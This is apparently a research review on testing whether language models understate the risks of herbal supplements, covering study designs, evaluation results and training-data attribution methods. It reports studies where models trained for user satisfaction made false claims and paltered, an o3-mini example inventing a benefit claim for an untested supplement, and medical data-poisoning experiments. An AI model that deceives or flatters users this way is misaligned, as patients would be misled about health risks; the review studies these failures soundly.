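The comparison with synthetic drugs is less reliable if the herbs and drugs are poorly matched. If the hazardous drugs on the list are better known for their dangers than the hazardous herbs, the model will flag more of the drugs even if it isn't biased toward either group.

Twin pairs avoid this problem because the two questions differ only in the name of the substance. For example, one asks about 10 mg of monacolin K from red yeast rice and the other about 10 mg of lovastatin. Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs and warns about both products in 55 pairs, neither in 15, only the drug in 24, and only the natural product in 6. Only the last two counts show an effect of the name. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests.

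That calculation treats the 100 pairs as independent, which they are not if many of them concern red yeast rice. There are few good twin pairs, so the larger set of matched drugs is still needed.

A twin pair can also identify a model that is too reassuring in general. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) mentions chatbots that suggested heartburn was likely benign without considering the patient's history. A model with that tendency might understate the risks of red yeast rice, but it should understate those of lovastatin equally.

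Each question needs a neutral wording, such as "Can turmeric supplements injure the liver?", and at least two loaded ones. "Since turmeric is natural, how much can I take without worrying about my liver?" presupposes safety, and "How badly is turmeric damaging my liver?" presupposes harm. If the researcher used only wordings that presuppose safety, a model that agrees with every user would seem to favour natural products. With both kinds, the same model would call turmeric safe in one answer and harmful in the other.

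The researcher should ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time, because chatbots choose their words partly at random, and then measure the share of answers that contain the warning. Some researchers take a majority vote instead, but a model that warns about kava in six answers out of ten would pass, even though four in ten users would get no warning. Asking about ten herbs 20 times each is also no substitute for asking about more herbs, because the 20 answers about kava all depend on what the model learned about kava.

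### Testing base models with log-odds

Because a base model only continues text, the researcher has to test it with unfinished sentences. One could be "Taking red yeast rice every day is generally considered". The researcher reads off the probabilities of "risky" and "safe" as the next word and calculates the log-odds:

ln[*p*(risky) / *p*(safe)]

Suppose the probabilities for the natural twin are 0.02 for "risky" and 0.06 for "safe". Its log-odds are ln(1/3), or −1.10. If both probabilities are 0.03 for lovastatin, its log-odds are 0. The gap of 1.10 means the odds of "risky" over "safe" are three times as high for the drug. The comparison between twins matters more than either figure alone, because "safe" may be a more common word than "risky" in that sentence. The researcher should also vary the sentence and the pair of words.

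Changing the text around a test sentence can show whether the model's trust is limited to sales language. The same sentence could follow a shop's product description, an encyclopedia entry or a question on a health forum. If the gap appears only after the product description, the model has learned how advertisements sound, and the third step of the marketing hypothesis fails.

For open models such as Olmo, the researcher can repeat the test on the copies released after each stage of training. This shows whether a gap comes from pretraining, in which case the base model already has it, or from post-training. But the raw size of the gap can mislead, because *Represented but misread* found that post-trained models generally give more extreme log-odds. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 in base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in post-trained ones. If a gap grows from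 0.3 to 1.0 while the standard deviation grows from 0.3 to 2.0, the gap has more than tripled in raw terms but halved relative to the model's usual variation.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, used probabilities in a similar way to test knowledge of synthetic drugs. They gave five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model unfinished sentences about what a drug treats and who must not take it. Each sentence had one correct disease and four wrong ones as possible endings, and the model's choice was the ending it gave the highest average probability per token. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on the drugs' uses but by only 5.0 points on their contraindications, where it stayed close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

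This test cannot show a lean, because every possible ending names a disease and none says the drug is safe for everyone. But it shows that a model can be poorly informed about harm even without supplement marketing. Rayeed and colleagues also searched Wikipedia articles and research abstracts for known facts about 574 drugs. They found 29 per cent of the uses and 16 per cent of the contraindications. Drugs are therefore an imperfect baseline for judging herbs. If a model overlooks the risks of both equally, the twin comparison will show no difference, even though both answers are too reassuring.

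### What the existing evaluations can show

The two Japanese studies of supplements, which put the same 180 questions to Copilot and ChatGPT, provide the most direct evidence. The questions were neutral, such as "Is turmeric effective against cancer?", and Liu and colleagues asked each one once per model or mode. The answers from Copilot and GPT-4 date from the summer of 2023, and those from GPT-4o from September 2024. Because the reference standard rated only three of the 180 pairings effective, the published totals reveal the direction of many errors:

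| System | Wrong answers | Unwarranted endorsements (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, balanced mode | 123 | 83 |
| Copilot, precise mode | 123 | 78 |
| Copilot, creative mode | 115 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 15 |

In two of Copilot's three modes, most errors favoured the supplement, which is a lean toward benefit when measured against the evidence. In most of its errors, ChatGPT mixed up "uncertain" and "not effective", but the totals do not show which label it wrongly gave in place of the other.

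Neither study can properly separate sensitivity from criterion, because three effective pairings are far too few to estimate a hit rate. The researchers also didn't ask about drugs, so a special trust in supplements and a general habit of saying that treatments work could explain the result equally well. The answers also varied with the disease. Across its three modes, Copilot endorsed supplements in 17 per cent of answers about cancer and 61 per cent of answers about high blood pressure. Developers may have trained their models to be especially careful about cancer, or the web may contain more rebuttals of cancer claims.

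Hedged wording makes such answers difficult to classify. ChatGPT used phrases such as "may help" in 297 of the 360 answers. In one answer about black vinegar and cancer, it wrote that no direct effect could be established, then suggested that the vinegar might reduce the risk. A reader hoping for good news might remember only the suggestion. Two physicians who judged the answers still agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72).

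The best evidence on presuppositions comes from Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*. They collected 1,945 health claims, including 766 true and 854 false ones, and put each to several models in five wordings. These ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article that treats the claim as a fact. Another model then judged whether each answer agreed with the claim. Because the set contains both true and false claims, the published percentages allow a signal detection analysis:

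| Model and wording | Agreed with true claims | Agreed with false claims | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, neutral question | 66% | 32% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| InstructGPT, "I am inclined to believe" | 82% | 53% | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| ChatGPT, neutral question | 72% | 26% | 1.23 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, "I read a study" | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 |
| ChatGPT, request for a supporting report | 90% | 52% | 1.23 | −0.67 |

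Here "yes" means agreeing with the claim, so a lower criterion means the model agrees more readily. The loaded wordings hardly changed how well the models told true claims from false ones, but they made both models much more likely to agree. This lean toward the user's view applied to health claims of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the models favor natural products.

The study also included 166 invented claims, such as that a liquid-only diet helps with depression. On neutral questions, the models agreed with 49 to 55 per cent of these, compared with 23 to 32 per cent of the false claims already in circulation. Fact-checkers had rebutted the existing false claims but not the invented ones. The result fits the idea that a model is more likely to accept an obscure claim about a herb when its training text contains no rebuttal, though the two sets of claims differ in other ways.

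In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, on 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or EU regulators had authorised. They translated the claims into 21 languages, ran each test three times and took a majority vote. Accuracy was about 97 per cent in English, 92 per cent in Korean and 89 per cent in Persian. Because all the claims were authorised, a model that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore cannot detect excessive trust, although it can show that models reject valid claims more often in some languages.

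Garg and Fetzer left out the claims that regulators had rejected. With those claims added, researchers could use the same material to test for a lean toward benign answers, as long as they treated rejected claims as unsupported rather than proven false. The paper's other dataset mixes 9,088 true and false public-health claims. The models were wrong 28 to 44 per cent of the time on these, but the rates combine both kinds of error, so they do not show whether the models were too trusting or too sceptical.

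Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, used newer models and real questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer patients. They selected questions that rested on a false assumption and that a doctor had declined to answer as asked. Here are the results for 100 of those questions:

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave an answer that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 88% | 73% |
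| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 of the 100 answers. For example, it told a woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe not to remove a splinter herself if the toe was getting worse, then began explaining how to remove it. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had made a correction and found that the correction took up no more than 5 per cent of the text in three of them. A test of supplement answers should therefore record how prominent a warning is and whether the rest of the answer contradicts it.

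*MedRedFlag* can show that models make errors, but not whether they lean toward benign answers. Sambara and colleagues note that they did not measure how often models correct patients who are right, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate a criterion.

Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, come closest to testing models on herb–drug interactions. They asked nine models five questions about each of 26 herbs and supplements in cancer care, including one about interactions. Reviewers who did not know which model had written an answer rated the models correct in 27 to 62 per cent of cases. The reviewers did not record whether the mistakes made the products look safer or more dangerous. All nine models were available by April 2025, and the oldest dates from 2023.

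Harder prompts have produced many bad answers, but these are even weaker evidence of a lean toward benign answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises a test of five chatbots in February 2025. Answers on nutrition and athletic performance were among the worst. The researchers designed the 250 questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem.

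Nobody appears to have published a balanced test of the leading models of late 2026 on supplement safety, herb–drug interactions or herbal liver injury. The most recent results come from small or narrow tests. One prompt in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) requested an article to persuade elderly people with diabetes to replace their drugs with natural remedies such as large amounts of bitter melon. Five of the 11 models wrote it, while the other six refused, hedged or wrote a correction. This prompt tests whether models comply with a harmful writing request, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models would answer a worried patient.

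In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth asked four chatbots about a real case. A man had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and spent three weeks in hospital. None of the four repeated the mistake, and Illingworth mainly criticized what they left out. If newer models rarely make false claims about supplements, researchers will have to focus on missing warnings, which most existing tests did not count.

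### Could post-training produce the same lean?

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training an assistant to satisfy its users. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for statements made without regard for their truth. In their main experiment, an assistant helped a shopper who wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The assistant had a list of product features that the shopper could not see. The researchers varied this list so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. Here, the reward was for immediate user satisfaction.

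| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

From the first row to the last, sensitivity fell from 2.34 to 1.55 and the criterion fell from 0.02 to −1.24. The model became somewhat worse at reporting the difference between good and bad products, and far more willing to say what the shopper wanted to hear. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. The middle row is especially relevant to natural substances because many of their risks are unknown. A model trained like this might say a substance is safe when nobody has studied it.

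The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and measuring the probability it gave each answer. After training, the model's claims to shoppers followed these probabilities much less closely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

Comparing a single assistant's multiple-choice probabilities with its written answers may help tell the two explanations apart. If marketing text taught the model that red yeast rice is harmless, both should be too favourable. If the written answers are reassuring only to please the user, the probabilities should stay close to the evidence. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough guide to what a model has learned.

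Training for user satisfaction also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A typical example would be an answer that accurately praises turmeric but omits the liver risk. After the training, each instance of paltering harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much as before. Post-training can therefore produce the same kind of omission as supplement marketing, even in conversations about televisions and vacuum cleaners.

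In one scenario in the study, the researchers told OpenAI's o3-mini to act as a health consultant recommending a "revolutionary" immunity supplement made with natural ingredients. They added that the product was not fully tested and might have mild side effects. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model disclosed both weaknesses but still recommended the supplement. It also wrote that the product had already helped many users, a claim that was not in its instructions.

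This is a single published example, and there is no version from before post-training to compare it with. The instructions also gave the model a product to promote. In a parallel scenario, GPT-4o mini praised the colour of a used car with engine misfires and suggested that the fault might be an easy fix. The salesperson role therefore explains the supplement answer at least as well as the word "natural" does. Replacing "natural ingredients" with "synthetic ingredients" in the same scenario would show whether the word has any effect of its own.

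The shopping experiment is also an extreme case, because developers of commercial assistants usually reward accuracy as well as satisfaction. Post-training can improve health answers, and Kaur and colleagues credit human feedback for ChatGPT performing better than InstructGPT. On neutral questions, the two models had the same criterion (0.03), but ChatGPT had higher sensitivity. It was better at telling true claims from false ones and no more reluctant to agree.

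Eagerness to please should make an assistant about as reassuring about lovastatin as about red yeast rice when the user hopes to hear that the product is safe. Marketing text should make the base model more reassuring about red yeast rice than about lovastatin, even when the question is neutral. A model could easily show both effects. The difference between the two products in the base model would then measure what pretraining contributed, and the change between neutral and hopeful wordings after post-training would measure the eagerness to please.

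## Tracing a model's answers to training documents

If a base model rates red yeast rice as safer than lovastatin, it learned to do so in pretraining, but any of billions of documents could have contributed. Researchers can search the corpus for text that matches or supports the model's output. They can also estimate each document's influence, which is how much the output would change if that document had been given more or less weight in training. The two methods often identify different documents, and only the second directly estimates which ones caused the answer.

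### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that *RELIANCE* used to find matches for GPT-4o's answers. The tool searches trillions of training tokens and builds on infini-gram, whose index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All copies of "turmeric is generally safe" are therefore next to each other in the index, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Doubling the size of the corpus adds only one step. OLMoTrace keeps the longest exact matches, then ranks the documents that contain them using BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher for shared words, especially rare ones.

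Exact matching works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens its ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's. Each new name split a long match into short ones that many documents share.

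Text search can also miss the sources of health answers. An assistant that writes "most people tolerate turmeric well" may have learned the idea from thousands of shop pages that never use those words. *RELIANCE* warns that even an exact match doesn't show where a model learned something. Text search is still an easy way to find candidate pages, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers.

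### Calculating an influence score

An influence score estimates how much an output measure, *f*, would change if a document, *z*, carried slightly more weight in training. For a single completion, *f* is usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation, which goes roughly like this:

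1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to minimise the average loss over the corpus, *J*. At the minimum, the gradient of *J* (its slope with respect to every parameter) is zero.
2. Now give *z* a small extra weight, ε. The new minimum is where the two gradients cancel out: ∇*J* + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0. Here *L*(*z*) is the document's own loss, the sum of −log *p* over its tokens.
3. Close to the old minimum, ∇*J* is roughly *H*Δθ, where Δθ is the change in the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change gives Δθ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
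4. This change in the parameters alters the output measure by about ∇*f* · Δθ.

Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

In a corpus of *N* documents, adding another copy of *z* corresponds to an ε of 1/*N*, and removing *z* corresponds to −1/*N*.

If a model had a single parameter, and raising it increased *f* at a rate of 3 and lowered the document's loss at a rate of 0.5, then ∇*f* would be 3 and ∇*L* would be −0.5. With a curvature of 2, the score would be −3 × ½ × (−0.5), or 0.75. With a curvature of 10, the score would fall to 0.15, because any change in the parameter would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus much more.

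The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, which it rarely does for large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate how *f* would change if the model learned from the document while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Even a perfect estimate of this change could differ from the result of retraining the model without the document.

### What the approximations change and cost

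The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method replaces it with a simpler approximation. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with a few much smaller matrices. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which pass information between words, as fixed.

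This made the curvature easy to handle, but the researchers still needed a gradient for every document. Calculating those for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and they would have to repeat it for each new question. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. They shortlisted 10,000 passages that shared words with the question, which misses any influence from pages that make the same point in other words. They also compressed the gradients of many questions so that they could score passages against all of them in one pass over a sample of about 10 million passages.

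A method called TRAK compresses the documents' gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, then estimates the curvature from those lists. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that TRAK did not scale well. The researchers used it to find sentences that state a given fact, and scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means that such a sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences to search.

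Their own method, TrackStar, compares a document with a question by taking the dot product of two vectors. Each vector is

*G* = *R*^(−½) *P* (∇*L* / √*V*),

rescaled to a length of one. Dividing by √*V*, the typical size of each part of the gradient, keeps a few extreme parameters from dominating. *P* is the random matrix that shortens the gradient. *R* stands in for the Hessian, and also reduces the weight of patterns that all the test questions share, such as a common sentence template. The rescaling keeps long documents from dominating.

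Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million documents. Their index stored 65,536 numbers for each document and took up 87 terabytes. Once the index is built, each new question requires only computing one new gradient and searching the index.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) later applied TrackStar to a current open model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* They scored 5.7 million documents, about 0.45 per cent of the unique documents in the model's corpus. The whole project, including sorting the corpus by topic and testing the results, took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

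In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the model's output. They train the model slightly toward and away from that output, then measure how its loss changes on each training document. They report better results than earlier methods. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to tag its answers with their source as it writes them. This could work for a new model if its developer labels shop pages and journal articles before training, but it cannot trace an existing model's answers.

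### What influential documents contain

Documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer about it. Chang and colleagues tested this with 5,415 simple facts, such as the country where a college is located. For each fact, they took the ten top-ranked documents, trained the model for a single step on each, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

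| Method | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

This comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, since its score approximates the effect of a small training step on the finished model. The comparison doesn't directly show how the documents affected the model during its original training. But the top documents help explain the gap. When the model answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential document was about a different man named Alemayehu. When it had to name a Dutchman's native language, the top document said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Similarly, a page about turmeric lattes might make the answer "safe" more likely without discussing safety.

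In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million passages by their influence on two Cohere models. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero.

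For math problems, the influential passages often showed how to solve that type of problem. A passage that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions each depended on different passages.

This suggests a test for natural substances. Many of the same pages should influence a model's answers about both kava and comfrey if it has absorbed a general habit of treating natural things as harmless, whereas different pages should influence each answer if it has learned about each herb separately. The researcher would need control questions, because identical wording alone can make influence scores correlate. Ruis and colleagues used control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation.

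Word order may matter too. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A case report titled "Acute hepatitis after turmeric use" names the harm before the substance, so it might do little to make a model complete "Turmeric can cause" with "hepatitis". Shop pages usually start with the product's name. Nobody appears to have tested whether this difference makes warnings less influential, but a researcher could check by measuring the influence of the same warning written in both orders.

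### The influence-to-token ratio

No published study appears to have applied attribution to supplement or wellness claims. For these claims, a suitable output measure is the log-odds of a reassuring completion against a hazard completion:

*f* = ln[*p*(safe) / *p*(risky)]

The measure *f* inverts the ratio used in the base-model test, so a document with positive influence makes the model more reassuring. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, a document's influence on *f* is its influence on "safe" minus its influence on "risky".

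*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of contrast to trace grammar and facts in small models. For two of the four grammatical patterns studied, scoring only the correct sentence was not enough to find the relevant training text. A supplement study could also subtract the score for lovastatin from the score for red yeast rice, for the same reason as in the base-model test.

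The researcher then adds up positive influence by type of source and compares it with the amount of text:

ratio = share of positive influence / share of tokens

A ratio above 1 means that a source contributes more positive influence than its size would suggest. In this invented example, the positive scores add up to 100 and the negative ones to −80:

| Type of page | Share of health tokens | Positive influence | Ratio | Negative influence | Net influence |
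|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 15% | 30 | 2.0 | −12 | +18 |
| Research papers | 20% | 10 | 0.5 | −32 | −22 |
| Everything else | 65% | 60 | 0.9 | −36 | +24 |

Per token, commercial pages contribute four times as much positive influence as research papers. But the ratio alone doesn't show that research papers, on balance, make the model less reassuring. Commercial pages would also still have a ratio of 2 if their negative influence were −30, which would cancel out the positive. Grosse and colleagues call adding up only positive scores "a very crude measure", because many small influences in random directions may largely cancel out. The net figures should therefore always appear next to the ratio.

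The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Suppose commercial pages account for 15 per cent of all health tokens, 40 per cent of the tokens about turmeric, and 30 per cent of the positive influence from turmeric pages. The ratio of their influence to their share of tokens is 2 when measured against all health tokens, but only 0.75 when measured against turmeric tokens. Commercial pages would then influence answers about turmeric because there are so many of them, not because each one is especially persuasive. Both ratios are worth reporting, since a developer could remove pages if there are too many, or look at what they say if each is unusually persuasive.

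Two studies have made similar comparisons between sources. Ruis and colleagues found that passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the most influential passages for mathematics as they would be in a random draw. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of WebOrganizer's 576 combinations of topic and format, then averaged the influence within each combination. To turn such averages into shares of total influence, a researcher has to multiply each one by the full size of its category and by the number of times the developer repeated its pages. Sampling only the Health topic, with the same limit, would take at most 240,000 documents, about 4 per cent of the sample Matlin and colleagues used, although pages on other topics might also influence the answers.

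A few pages can supply much of a source's total influence. In one model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the question. The researcher should therefore recalculate the ratio on many random resamples of websites to see how much it depends on which sites were sampled.

The influence formula also works for text that was never in the corpus, so the researcher could use it to study omissions. For example, they could add a liver warning to a shop page and score both versions. The difference would estimate how much the model's answer would have changed if the seller had included the warning. The original page's score isn't enough to estimate this, because a page's gradient depends only on the words it contains.

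### Where influence scores go wrong

Near-duplicates make it especially hard to trace a model's answers to supplement marketing. Suppose 50 shops paste in the same manufacturer's description of turmeric. Removing one copy changes almost nothing because 49 remain, but removing all 50 could have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate scores. Conversely, multiplying the effect of adding the first copy by 50 would overstate the effect of adding all 50, because the fiftieth copy changes the model less than the first.

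Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by adding, for each pair of documents, a term that depends on whether the two affect the output in similar ways. Their estimates matched the results of retraining better than simple sums did, but they tested only small models, none of which were language models.

A document's length can distort its score in either direction. A long page has more tokens, so its gradient can be large even if little of the page is relevant. Without rescaling, a version of TrackStar scored 0.003 at finding documents that stated a fact; with rescaling, it scored 0.252. But rescaling gives short texts extra weight. In one of the models that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences for factual questions were fragments without a main verb, such as a city and a date. A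 short product description could get an inflated score for the same reason.

With rescaled scores, dividing by each source's share of tokens also stops making sense, because every document then counts about equally, whatever its length. Cutting all pages into passages of 512 tokens, the length that Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. used, would largely solve both problems.

Scores for single pages are also noisy. When Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to find the document that had most influenced their model to answer that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, it returned a page about a video-game podcast. Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the ten top-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern or fact being tested. With the best method, 86 per cent of these sentences contained the pattern for the easiest pattern tested, and 30 per cent for the hardest. For facts, the best figures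 were 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on another. Averages were more reliable. In most tests, sentences with the pattern or fact scored higher on average than the rest. Researchers could therefore reasonably report the influence of shop pages as a group, but they should not attribute an answer to a single shop.

Group results can still be hard to interpret. Matlin and colleagues found that the most influential category for a test of social common sense was customer-support pages about literature. The reason isn't clear from the category's name, and a "commercial" label might be just as uninformative. The researcher would have to read a sample of the influential pages to check whether claims, writing style or repeated phrases account for their scores.

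Scores calculated from a finished model may also miss the sources of what it learned early. Once a model has learned something well, pages that repeat it produce only small gradients, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this hides the sources of very common facts. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that literature-related text was more influential early in training and scientific and technical text later. OLMo 2 1B learned social stereotypes in the first few per cent of pretraining. If a model learned equally early that herbs are harmless, a score from its final version could miss the pages responsible. Researchers can repeat the calculation at several points in training when an open model has saved intermediate versions.

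Post-training also makes it harder to trace an assistant's answers to pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues and Matlin and colleagues calculated the documents' gradients on the base model and the questions' gradients on a version tuned to follow instructions, which requires a strong simplifying assumption about how the later training changed the model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence scores to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned, but it compared its approximation with other methods on a very small model trained in one stage. For a question about marketing text, scoring the base model's own completions is safer. The result would explain the base model's lean toward natural substances, but it would not explain everything the assistant says.

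Grosse and colleagues worked mostly at Anthropic and Ruis and colleagues partly at Cohere, so they could study those companies' models. Outsiders can study only models with public training data, and results from one model may not apply to another. According to MATS, a research programme that supported the work on Olmo 3, the team later repeated its study on two more open models. Making the models forget influential topics harmed the corresponding skill in both, but the parts of the corpus that mattered differed between them.

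### Checking the scores by removal and retraining

The most direct check is to remove the pages with high scores, train the model again, and see whether its answers change as predicted. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in reverse order. They removed every sentence with a given grammatical pattern, confirmed that a new model no longer handled the pattern well, and then tested whether influence scores could identify the removed sentences. For words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative, accuracy fell from 86 to 54 per cent after the removal.

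Facts were much harder to remove. After the team deleted the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points. A belief such as "turmeric is safe" could be just as hard to remove if the model can infer it from pages about cooking.

Ruis and colleagues tested their scores on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential documents reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

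Retraining a large model is expensive, so Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains an existing model to forget chosen documents. On the test of social common sense, forgetting the most influential documents in a topic did clearly more damage than forgetting random ones from the same topic. There was weak evidence of this effect on one of the other three tests and none on the remaining two. On one of those two, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining, because a model can sometimes recover what it seemed to have forgotten.

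Removing whole documents with high attribution scores may not help much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that traced toxic language in a small model. Dropping the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Much of the harm came from a few words inside otherwise harmless documents.

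The study, *IF-GUIDE* (2025), then penalised only those words and their neighbours during training. On one measure, this reduced toxicity from 0.557 to 0.101, while a simple word filter reduced it to 0.413. On a supplement page, a phrase such as "no known side effects" might similarly influence a model more than the rest of the text. However, penalising such phrases cannot teach the model warnings that the page leaves out.

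For supplements, the check would need at least three small models. The first would train on the full corpus. The second would train without the highest-scoring commercial pages, and the third without the same number of tokens from randomly chosen commercial pages about the same substances. The researcher should replace the removed text with other text so that all three models train on the same amount. If the second and third models differed equally from the first, the scores would be no more informative than the label "commercial". If the second was clearly less reassuring than the first about red yeast rice but not about lovastatin, that would support both the scores and the marketing hypothesis.

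The test sentences should differ from those used to calculate the scores. Each version of the corpus also needs several training runs, because a change of 0.3 in the log-odds would mean little if two runs on the same corpus differed by 0.4. Sindlinger and colleagues could afford only one run per version.

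## Testing the cause by changing what a model is trained on

Researchers can test a cause by removing influential pages and retraining the model, or by adding marketing text to its training and checking whether its answers become more reassuring. Nobody appears to have published the second experiment for natural substances. Researchers have run similar ones with false medical statements, state propaganda, altered facts and articles about biology, and the results suggest what to expect and what to control for.

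### Why correlation cannot settle the question

Popular supplements have more marketing than obscure ones, but they also have more research behind them and often milder risks. Suppose 80 of 100 heavily marketed products are low-risk, compared with 50 of 100 products with little marketing. A perfectly accurate model would call only those 130 products low-risk. Across all 200, heavy marketing and being called low-risk would have a correlation of 0.31, even though marketing had no effect on the model.

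A researcher could limit the comparison to products with the same risk in the reference standard. The products would still differ in how much research exists on them, in how long people have eaten the plant as food, and in ways that nobody recorded.

Even a very strong correlation between training data and a model's answers doesn't prove that the data caused the answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the training data of three open model families with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. But the three pretraining corpora contained very similar positions, so the study could not show how a model would answer if its corpus leaned the other way. Post-training may also contribute to the correlation, because positions that are common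 on the web may also be popular with the people who write and rate post-training examples.

To rule out such explanations, the researcher has to control what the model reads.

### What happened when researchers changed the training text

The closest experiment in medicine is by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that the team compared these models with others trained on the clean data and had clinicians assess the output blind. The planted text was false, whereas much supplement marketing is accurate but leaves out the risks, so the experiment does not show that such omissions can also affect models.

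State propaganda is a closer parallel to marketing, because in both cases an interested party produces a lot of favourable text that then spreads to ordinary web pages. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched an open multilingual corpus for text that matched Chinese state media and found it in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Sales copy could likewise make up a larger share of pages about turmeric than of a corpus as a whole.

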